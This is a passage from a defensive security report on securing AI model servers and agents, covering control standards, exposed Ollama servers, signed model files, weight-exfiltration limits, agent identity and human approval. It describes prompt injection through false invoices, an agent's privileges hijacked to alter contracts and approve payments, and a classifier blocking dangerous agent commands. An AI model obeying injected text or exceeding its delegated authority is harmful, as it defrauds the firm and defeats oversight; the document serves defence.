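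| CM-4, impact analysis | Work out what a change might break | Repeat tests of the model's behaviour after small changes |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Find known flaws and patch them | Limit what the model can do if its flaw has no patch |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop files from leaving the network | Limit what people can extract through ordinary answers |
| SI-10, input validation | Reject data in the wrong format | Treat correctly formatted text as potentially hostile |

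A new interpretation can also make a control seem more effective than it is. For control SI-3(8), which deals with unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking a model's input for system commands in much the same way as software checks for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. This works for databases because their commands follow a formal grammar, so a program can distinguish them from data. But an instruction to a language model can be any sentence in any language. For example, "Our bank details have changed" could come from a fraudster or from an honest supplier that has switched banks, and checking the grammar cannot distinguish the two.

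A few requirements have no real precedent. SP 800-53 generally assumes that software either has a flaw or does not, so it has no control that sets how many hostile emails in a thousand may deceive a component. It also has no rule for when two approvers are copies of the same model. Deletion is another example. If the firm trains its model on supplier records and later has to erase one supplier's data, it can wipe the files in the usual way, but the weights may still hold some of what the model learned from them. Whoever writes an overlay has to draft these requirements without an established test to copy.

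### Evidence that minimum standards reduce harm

The best evidence on minimum standards comes from ordinary IT, and much of it concerns Cyber Essentials. Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, assessed the scheme at Lancaster University with UK government funding. They drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They also interviewed four small firms, including a finance company and a hotel business, and modelled their networks on paper. They then judged, without attacking any real systems, whether the five Cyber Essentials controls would stop a remote attacker using widely available tools. They judged that the controls fully mitigated 131 of the 200 vulnerabilities, partly mitigated 61 and did not mitigate the other eight.

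*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, the later journal version by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, counted only the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of the four firms. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69%), partly mitigated 40 (29%) and failed against two. In 38 of the 40 partly mitigated cases, the firm would be exposed until the vendor released a patch. Patching contributed to more mitigations than any other control.

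The British government often quotes a higher figure from this research. DSIT states that the controls mitigated 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities, as the Lancaster team did in its 2015 summary. That figure includes vulnerabilities that were only partially mitigated. About two-thirds is fairer, and *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) also reports the result as 131 out of 200.

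Such and colleagues acknowledge that even the two-thirds figure depends on firms applying the controls almost perfectly. They also excluded dishonest insiders, targeted attacks and phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks a person into giving something away. Phishing is the closest human equivalent of prompt injection, because both work by persuasion and don't need a software bug. The Lancaster results therefore give the invoice firm a good reason to patch its server, but they provide no evidence about whether the controls would protect its agent.

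For DSIT's evaluation, consultants surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. This is weak evidence, because the organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security. The consultants could not calculate a response rate for holders, because the companies that issue certificates passed on the survey link. Only 6% of the uncertified organisations the consultants telephoned took part, and they could not match the two groups in detail. They also did not measure how many attacks succeeded, partly because successful attacks can be rare and victims may not want to disclose them.

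Insurance claims are a more objective measure. DSIT cites an NCSC finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, gives a newer figure of 92%, which comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. Neither source gives the number of policies or claims behind its percentage.

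Selection could explain much of this difference. Fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations had a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record, and those that get one may be more careful in other ways. As an invented example, suppose that certification has no effect, and that each year 2 in 1,000 careful firms make a claim, compared with 12 in 1,000 careless ones. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the certified group will make 75% fewer claims (2.5 per 1,000 firms, compared with 10). Certificate holders did tell DSIT that they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway, but 35% gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified, so not all of them joined because they were unusually careful.

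Simple comparisons can also be biased in the other direction and make the five controls look harmful, because attacks lead firms to improve their security. The British government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to improve their adherence to the controls later.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found this in Israel. They used a mandatory official survey and studied the 993 firms that knew about a 2017 government security directive. In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents. To correct for this, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many controls a firm has but should not affect its incidents in any other way. They chose whether the firm said it had fully implemented the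 directive, since firms that had done so probably adopted their controls before the incidents in the survey.

With this correction, more controls led to fewer incidents. For the firms most at risk, Gandal and colleagues estimated that adopting all six basic controls, such as up-to-date software and two-factor login, cut the chance of having to handle an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. This is stronger evidence than the insurance figures, but it depends on the instrument. A firm that fully implements a directive of more than 140 pages may also train its staff better or watch its network more closely, which may explain some of the benefit. The survey also counted both attempted and successful attacks.

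Basic controls likely reduce harm, though probably by less than the 80% or 92% in the insurance figures. The evidence is strongest for controls on the host. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) ranks reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers first and patching quickly second, and the Lancaster team also found patching the most useful control. None of this research tested limits on what an AI agent may do, so the invoice firm has to justify its payment cap with arithmetic rather than evidence that such caps have reduced losses elsewhere.

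## Securing the computers that run the model

A baseline for an AI host can start with eight controls, listed roughly in the order a firm would put them in place.

| Control | Failure it prevents | What an assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of model servers, model files and keys | Machines that nobody patches or watches | Scans the network for servers missing from the list |
| Login on every model endpoint | Strangers using or replacing the model | Sends a request without credentials and expects a refusal |
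| No internet exposure without a recorded need | Attacks by anyone who scans the internet | Scans every port from outside |
| Prompt updates | Break-ins through published flaws | Compares running versions with the vendors' releases |
| Signed model files in a data-only format | Files that run hidden code or that someone has altered | Changes one byte in a copy and tries to load it |
| Separation of tenants | One user reading another's data | Leaves a pattern in GPU memory and looks for it from another account |
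| Closed-off management interfaces | Control of the machine from beneath its operating system | Tries to reach them from the office network and from the model server |
| Encryption in storage and, on rented machines, in use | Data theft from a stolen disk, or by the landlord's staff | Reads a disk in another computer and checks the hardware's signed report |

### Finding every model server

A developer can install a model server on a spare machine in minutes without telling the IT department. The head of Censys, an internet-scanning company, told Sabin (2026) that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building their own AI applications (*Companies are building with AI*). An assessor therefore needs to compare the firm's list with a scan of its network.

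The scan has to look beyond default ports and confirm what it finds. Programs receive network traffic through numbered ports, and Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, uses port 11434 by default. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers found in Censys' *Ollama Drama* were on other ports, so a scan of 11434 alone would miss them. An open port is also weak evidence of a model server, because unrelated programs may use the same one. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counts a model server as confirmed only if the program identifies itself and there is evidence of a model behind it.

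For each server, the inventory should record who is responsible for it, the software version, the model files and their hashes, the keys stored on it, and the networks that can reach it. An assessor will need all of these for the later checks.

### Login and internet exposure

A newly installed Ollama server accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. It doesn't ask for a login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*), which is reasonable as long as nobody else can reach it. But someone who wants to use the model from a second computer can change one setting to make the server listen on the network. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then list, run or copy the models, or create new ones.

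A stranger who can create models may be able to replace the model behind the invoice firm's agent with an altered one of the same name. The harness would not detect the change, and the altered model could approve every false invoice within the payment limits. That would harm the firm more than a stranger using its GPUs for free.

The usual remedy is to leave the server on its local address and put remote access behind a VPN or a proxy, a program that checks each caller's login before passing on the request. A standard could state, "Every model endpoint shall refuse any request without a valid credential, including requests from the firm's own network." The last clause guards against an attacker who has already taken over an employee's laptop.

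Attackers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that looked like misconfigured model servers. The first malicious request came within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, or about 1,100 each per day. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection and so benefits from alarming numbers, but most of the activity it recorded was fairly mild. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information about the server, such as its version or its list of models, and only about 6% of the addresses sending requests ever tried to get a model to generate anything.

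### How many model servers are open

Published counts for 2025 and 2026 range from under 8,000 to over 320,000, mostly because the surveys counted different things. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 15 programs for serving models. The Censys survey that Sabin reports covered 44 AI-related products, and about 63% of its total comes from two that are not model servers, the workflow tool n8n and the agent OpenClaw.

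The length of a survey also affects its count. For *Silent Brothers*, researchers from the security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys to scan for Ollama servers for 293 days and counted every distinct host. They saw 36% of those hosts only once. Home internet connections often change address, so the total probably includes some machines several times. The roughly 23,000 hosts that appeared persistently are a better guide to how many servers are open on a typical day.

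Some surveys depend on a search engine's coverage. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a search that Cisco Talos had run seven months earlier on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The number of Ollama servers found rose from 1,139 to more than 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them.

| Survey | What it counted | Date or period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
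| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Model services, 15 programs | Published May 2025 | 320,102 |
| Sabin, with Censys data | Systems running 44 AI products | July 2026 | Nearly 268,000 |
| SentinelLABS | Distinct Ollama hosts | 293 days | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Cornelißen, with Rapid7 data | Open Ollama servers | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

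*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a standard web login. But an exposed server isn't necessarily usable. When Censys sent two harmless questions to 10,600 open Ollama servers, only about 1,500 answered either one. Some of the others may have had no model installed, or hardware too slow to reply in time.

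The Rapid7 survey gives the best evidence of actual intrusion. The security company read the list of models on each of the 7,675 servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). On 3,091 servers, the list contained odd marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own IP address. On 1,817, it contained models loaded from a bare numerical address. Curious researchers rather than criminals may have left some of the markers, but someone who can leave a marker can probably also leave a harmful model. The firm's assessor can run the same check by comparing the server's list of models with the inventory.

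SentinelLABS rates open servers with "tool-calling" as the most severe risk and found the feature on 48% of the hosts it surveyed. This probably overstates the danger, because a tool call does nothing without a harness (the software that carries it out), and the survey doesn't establish how many hosts were connected to one.

### Patching the inference server and GPU software

NewMaxx (2026) describes a serious flaw in Ollama that the security company Cyera disclosed in May 2026. The flaw was an "out-of-bounds read", in which a program reads past the end of the data it was given and into adjacent memory. With three web requests and no login, an attacker could obtain passwords for other services, the instructions given to the model, or other users' conversations. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, and Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were reachable from the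 internet.

Ollama had released a fix on 25 February, but the release notes didn't say that it concerned security. The flaw got an official identifier only on 28 April, 62 days later. A firm that installs updates within 14 days, but only once they are labelled as security updates, would have been exposed for over two months. A safer rule for inference servers is "The firm shall install every release within 14 days, whether or not the vendor describes it as a security update."

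Under this rule, the firm would have to retest the agent after each update, because a new version of the inference server can change how it formats the model's input and therefore how the model behaves. With frequent releases, that could mean testing every two weeks. Requiring a login on the endpoint makes a delay in updating less dangerous, because it keeps strangers from reaching the flaw.

The update mechanism also needs protection. In April, other researchers published two flaws in the program that updates Ollama on Windows. An attacker could combine them to install lasting malicious code, and the program's signature check did nothing. An assessor should therefore confirm that the updater is switched on and that it rejects unsigned packages.

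An AI host also depends on many libraries, drivers and firmware programs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes an attack from December 2022, when a malicious package called torchtriton got in among the components of PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building models. A firm can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version and hash of every library it installs. The same control should cover GPU drivers and firmware, and updating these usually means taking the server out of service temporarily.

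### Model files that cannot run code

Many older model files use "pickle", a format from the Python programming language that can contain instructions as well as numbers. A computer that opens such a file carries out the instructions before the model produces any output. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged.

The firm could require its server to load weights only from data-only formats, and an assessor could test this by trying to load a harmless pickle file. Some models also come with program code in separate files, and the server should refuse to run that code unless someone at the firm has reviewed it. The program that reads the weights still needs patching even if the firm uses only data-only formats, because the Ollama flaw was in the code that reads GGUF, which is one of them.

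A signature on the hashes protects against replacement. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The list should include hashes of the tokenizer and configuration files. Before loading the model, the firm's server recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Changing one byte makes the check fail, and nobody can produce a new signature without the private key.

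If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the firm can sign the copy it has tested. That signature shows only that the model hasn't changed since the test, but this is enough to detect a later swap by an intruder.

### Tenants and management interfaces

Many AI data centres divide a single GPU among several tenants (customers or departments that share hardware) to keep it busy. In a report quoted by SecurityWeek, the company Lava Labs warns that systems "originally designed for trusted operators" now run work for unrelated customers.

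In Guo and Tomlinson's example, if nobody clears a GPU's memory when one job ends, the next tenant may be able to read what is left in it. For the invoice firm, that could be a supplier's bank details. Tenants may also break out of their isolated environments or infer secrets from how the shared hardware behaves.

The simplest requirement is to give each tenant whole GPUs and clear the GPUs' memory before anyone else uses them. An assessor can test this by writing a recognisable pattern into memory, ending the job, then logging in as a second tenant and searching for the pattern. Whole GPUs cost more, since a tenant that needs a tenth of one pays for all of it. The firm owns its server, so it has no other tenants to guard against unless it lends spare capacity to other companies.

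A server usually contains a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators restart the machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware remotely. The BMC works independently of the operating system, so ordinary security software doesn't detect what it does. An attacker who controls it can plant code in the firmware that starts the machine, and Guo and Tomlinson note that such code can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk.

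The firm should therefore put the BMC on a separate network with its own passwords, and block access to it from the office network, the internet and the model server itself. The block on the model server is the easiest to forget, but without it a break-in through the inference software can become permanent. An assessor can try to connect from each of the three places, then try the manufacturer's default password.

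### What encryption and attestation prove

Encrypting a disk protects the data on it if someone steals the disk or the firm throws it away carelessly. It does nothing against an intruder on a running server, because the server has already unlocked the disk. It also fails if the firm stores the key next to the data.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a computer is using it. The processor creates a protected area, encrypts its contents whenever they leave the chip for main memory, and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading them. A customer could then run a private model on a rented machine without trusting the provider's administrators.

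The customer can't see inside the machine, so it relies on a procedure called attestation:

1. The customer sends the machine a random number, so that it can't reply with an old report.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the firmware and software that it has started.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
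5. If everything matches, the customer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started a particular set of programs, but those programs may still have flaws. A server running the vulnerable version of Ollama could produce a valid report and still leak its memory to anyone who sent the right requests.

The guarantee also depends on nobody tampering with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a circuit board between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They used the recordings to recover keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed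 to stop such physical attacks.

Confidential computing is therefore useful against an administrator who works remotely, but much less useful against one who can open the server. A baseline that relies on it should also require locked server rooms and a record of who enters them. It should specify whose chips the customer accepts and what happens when a signing key leaks. The invoice firm has little need for any of this while its server is in its own building, because the administrators are its own staff.

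### SP 800-239 and the two gap analyses

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, NIST Special Publication 800-239, responds to the US government's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. This draft still appears to be the only version.

The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a control overlay. It divides a data centre into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs the models, the storage zone holds data and weights, the access zone connects to the outside world, and the management zone runs and monitors the rest. In an AI data centre, much of the added risk is in the access zone, because it handles customer requests and brings in outside data. The draft calls for logging questions and answers in that zone, partly to detect "distillation", in which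 someone sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper copy on its answers.

Its other recommendations include checking every user and device continuously, using hardware that verifies software at start-up, and having a person approve a model before it goes into service. These are sensible but too general to assess. For example, the draft says that the gateway for AI requests "should be rigorously monitored and secured", but does not define "rigorously". NIST presents the document as groundwork for later guidelines, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that a final version could be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were.

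The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to a separate project. According to the draft, confidential computing keeps data from the data centre's own operators. TEE.fail shows that this claim depends on who has physical access to the machines, which in turn depends on the buildings and staff that the draft excludes.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines how well general standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, fit a data centre that one company uses to train frontier models. It finds that many of their controls still apply but some of their assumptions don't. Ordinary network security inspects traffic as it enters and leaves the network. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between accelerators, at speeds that inspection equipment may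 not be able to match, and some of these internal networks have no point where traffic can be inspected.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. SP 800-239 discusses checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from breakdowns. The Foundation points out that they are also portable copies that existing standards don't protect well enough. A laboratory could guard its finished weights closely and still lose them from a folder of backups. The Foundation recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and treating checkpoint storage and management networks as highly privileged.

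*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input from 21 experts and focuses on attacks by states. IAPS judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against "side-channel" attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions. It also worries about tampering with equipment before delivery. IAPS wants a dedicated standard that starts with current good practice and adds stricter levels later.

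The two analyses are more specific than SP 800-239 about what a state might do, but neither contains finished requirements that a laboratory could adopt. An overlay on SP 800-53 is the quickest way to get them. It could apply now to BMCs and checkpoints, whose necessary controls are well understood. Monitoring traffic between accelerators is harder, and a standard that required it today might depend on equipment that doesn't exist.

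### The arithmetic of stealing weights

Model weights have one property that helps defenders, which is their size. IAPS notes that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A thief has to move it, and the time this takes is easy to calculate:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Smaller things leave much faster:

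| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Same model at half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A year of the invoice firm's emails | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| A small add-on file from fine-tuning | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
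| Source code for a training method | 10 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 0.08 seconds |

(The email figure assumes 500 emails a day, 250 working days and 100 kilobytes per email.)

Limiting egress, the traffic leaving a network, gives the defender more time to detect a theft. A thief could complete a two-hour transfer in one evening after the staff go home, whereas a 93-day transfer gives the laboratory three months to notice. A thief who hid the theft by using only a tenth of the permitted speed would need about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. If the laboratory never examines its outgoing traffic, the limit delays the theft but does not prevent it.

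A laboratory should calculate the limit from the smallest version of the model worth stealing. Developers routinely compress models to about half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, and SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model formats on open Ollama servers were of this kind. If stealing a 500-gigabyte version is to take at least 90 days, the limit has to be about half a megabit per second.

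The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes. Ten connections limited to one megabit per second each could together carry the full model out in just over nine days. IAPS warns that thieves may use the management network instead of the main one, and someone could bypass both by carrying the data out on a disk. To check the limit, an assessor can send a 75-megabyte file from several machines at once, including one on the management network. If the limit is one megabit per second in total, no copy should finish in less than ten minutes.

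Some thefts are too small for such a limit to matter. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centre security published by FAR.AI, says an important algorithmic secret may be just a few lines of code. Distillation also gets around the limit, because the thief never copies the weights and uses only the answers the model is supposed to give.

How much the limit slows normal work depends on what the model produces. One megabit per second can carry text to roughly 2,000 people at ten words a second each, before counting the extra data that networks add to each message. A single two-megabyte image would occupy the whole connection for 16 seconds. The limit may suit a research group, but a commercial service with millions of users would need a far higher one, which would also shorten the time a theft takes. At this limit of one megabit per second, the laboratory would need 93 days to send its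 own model to a second site, unless it sent encrypted disks instead.

SP 800-239 mentions rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security data centres but does not suggest a rate limit. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for serving models from heavily protected sites. RAND thinks such sites could be built now with proven technology, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

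The invoice firm would gain almost nothing from an egress limit. Its model is public, and its emails and fine-tuning files are small enough that an attacker could copy them out within a day or so, even over a very slow connection. The firm would do better to restrict where the server can send data, since an invoice agent needs to reach only a few known systems.

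## Giving an agent its own identity and limited permissions

The quickest way to connect the invoice agent to the payment system is to give it the login of someone in accounts, say Anna. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post based on public comments, describes this as a common pattern. But the payment log then shows Anna's name for both her payments and the agent's, so after a fraud the firm can't tell which of them made the payment. The agent can also do everything Anna can, which may include adding new suppliers. If it misbehaves, the firm can't cut it off without locking Anna out too.

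Sharing one key among several agents is nearly as bad. Anyone who steals it from the least protected agent gets the access of all of them, and replacing the key interrupts every agent at once. The theft may also go unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools flag departures from normal behaviour, and requests made under a trusted agent's identity can look normal.

An agent needs its own account and key so that the log can record, for example, that the invoice agent made a payment on Anna's behalf.

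### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a person who isn't allowed to do it. The term dates from a 1988 paper by Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database but the agent does, so the agent answers.

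In the invoice firm, suppose an intern called Ben may read invoices but not pay them. Ben asks the agent to pay one for 1,840 euros. If the payment server checks only the agent's permission, it will pay. The remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person it is acting for have permission:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do

Ben and the agent have no payment permissions in common, so the agent may not make payments for him. If Anna may pay up to 50,000 euros but the agent may only pay amounts below 5,000, any payment she requests through it must also be below 5,000.

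This check doesn't stop a fraudster who sends the agent a false invoice. The agent is working through the mailbox on Anna's behalf, and both are allowed to pay invoices, so the payment passes. The payment server can't check the fraudster's permissions because the fraudster has no account at the firm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, because outside text leads the agent to act with the user's authority. To deal with prompt injection, the firm needs limits on the payments themselves and ways to separate trusted from untrusted input.

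The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only when deploying it. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

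### From registration to revocation

Most of the necessary machinery exists in OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's email without learning the password. An authorisation server issues the app an access token, a string of characters that the app attaches to each request. For the invoice agent, the process could work like this:

1. The firm registers the agent with its authorisation server, recording who is responsible for it, what it is for and its public key. The harness keeps the matching private key.
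2. When Anna starts the day's run, the harness proves that it has the private key and receives a token. The token names both Anna and the agent, works only on the payment server, allows only supplier look-ups and invoice payments, and expires after ten minutes.
3. The agent starts a sub-agent to read attachments. The authorisation server gives the sub-agent its own token, which allows it to look up suppliers but not to pay them. Each such delegation can remove permissions but never add any.
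4. The payment server checks the token on every call, then checks the requested payment against the firm's limits.
5. To revoke the agent's access, the firm deletes its registration. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens, and the existing ones expire within ten minutes.

Ten minutes may be too long for payments. If the payment server had no daily cap, an agent making one payment a second could make 600 payments of just under 5,000 euros in that time, nearly 3 million euros in total. The payment server should also check with the authorisation server before each payment that the agent is still registered.

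An ordinary token is a "bearer" token, which works for anyone who has it. NIST suggests Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to also prove that it holds a particular private key. The harness should attach the tokens itself and keep them out of the model's input, because the model can repeat anything in it. NIST warns that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

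Delegation gets harder as the chain of agents gets longer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that the authority at every step be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant. A payment server could then refuse a sub-agent that nobody had authorised. Narrower tokens also limit what an attacker can do after taking over a sub-agent.

### What OAuth and the Model Context Protocol leave out

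The current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply OAuth to tool servers that an agent reaches over the web. They make authorisation optional, so a server can accept requests from anyone and still conform to the protocol. They don't apply to tool servers that run on the agent's own computer and exchange text with it directly. Those servers take their credentials from the local environment, in practice often from a long-lived key in a settings file. The firm's baseline has to make authorisation mandatory for both kinds of server.

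Servers that do use these rules are well protected against misdirected tokens. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other, so a dishonest tool server can't use the agent's token to make payments elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers to pass the tokens they receive to other services. But short token lifetimes are only a recommendation.

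The July 2026 version adds a defence against "mix-up" attacks, in which a dishonest authorisation server tricks a client into sending it a code or token issued by an honest one. The client must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it. But servers don't yet have to include the name, and the client may proceed without it unless the server has announced that it will send it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the changes as clarifying established practice rather than introducing new concepts.

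OAuth expresses permissions as "scopes", such as "files:read". If the agent needs a scope that its token lacks, MCP recommends that a client acting for a user request a new token with the missing scope and all the earlier ones. This is convenient for long tasks, but it means the agent's permissions can grow as it works. The firm's authorisation server should refuse any scope that isn't in the agent's registration.

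Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) identifies four other gaps. The token identifies the client program, so 200 agents running inside one program share an identity. A scope can permit payments without limiting their size. When one agent calls another, the server at the end of the chain can identify only its immediate caller. And the authorisation rules don't require anyone to record why a call was allowed. Tigera sells software to fill these gaps, but its reading of the rules seems right.

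Some extensions to OAuth would help. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a single transaction instead of a broad scope. The harness could ask for a token with these details:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "invoice_payment",
      "actions": ["pay"],
      "supplier_id": "S-0417",
      "invoice_no": "2026-1183",
      "amount_eur": 1840
    }
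  ]
}
```

A payment server that enforces these details would reject the token for any other payment. But an authorisation server that grants every well-formed request would also grant a request to pay a false invoice. Something other than the agent has to confirm that the firm owes the money.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting the cumulative effect of an agent's actions was one of the main unsolved problems. A server that judges each payment separately might allow ten payments of 4,000 euros to a supplier that is owed only 4,000. The firm's daily cap is a crude way to limit the total, and matching payments to orders would be better.

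### What six national cyber agencies ask for

In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts ask developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. Organisations should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

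The agencies also want a central service to check every request while the agent is running. For high-impact actions, they recommend credentials issued only when the agent needs them. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent misled by a fraudulent email may also misjudge the risk of its next action. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Here too, copies of one model should count as a single approver.

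The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice fits poorly with these recommendations, because an organisation that followed it would have few high-impact actions to approve. The agencies presumably expect many organisations to use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

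As a middle course, the invoice firm could have the agent read each invoice and fill in a payment request. Ordinary software would then compare the request with an order that a staff member had entered, so a misread invoice would usually cause a delay instead of a wrong payment.

### NIST's identity project

NIST's work on the same problem is at an earlier stage. The February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) mostly asks questions. It asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie that action to a person's approval. It lists existing standards that might help, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities.

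The project will start with agents that organisations run themselves and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore cover the invoice agent, but not a supplier's agent that writes to it.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The August blog post drew on them to warn against shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access and excessive reliance on human approval. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. NIST has also published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. (The NCCoE is the NIST centre that runs the project.)

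NIST plans to publish a practice guide with examples built from commercial products, but it is still collecting comments on the project. NIST's guidance isn't binding, though the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that it often influences what customers and regulators expect. For now, NIST's project gives the invoice firm a useful list of standards but no finished requirements.

### Which actions need a person's approval

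The firm can sort the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the firm undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Very little | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order | Just under 5,000 euros | Easily, until the money leaves | Allow after a delay |
| Pay an invoice with no matching order | Just under 5,000 euros | Easily, until the money leaves | Ask a person first |
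| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments to that supplier | Only for future payments | Leave to two people |
| Delete payment records | A hidden fraud | Only from a backup | Refuse |

The firm should count the harm from repeated actions. For example, 500 payments of only 40 euros each come to 20,000 euros. The firm can estimate the worst loss by multiplying the most the agent can spend in a day by the number of days before someone notices. Under the firm's daily cap, checking the payments only once every five working days would allow a loss of 100,000 euros.

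### How often people approve without reading

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

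Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a separate automated check that allows or blocks actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

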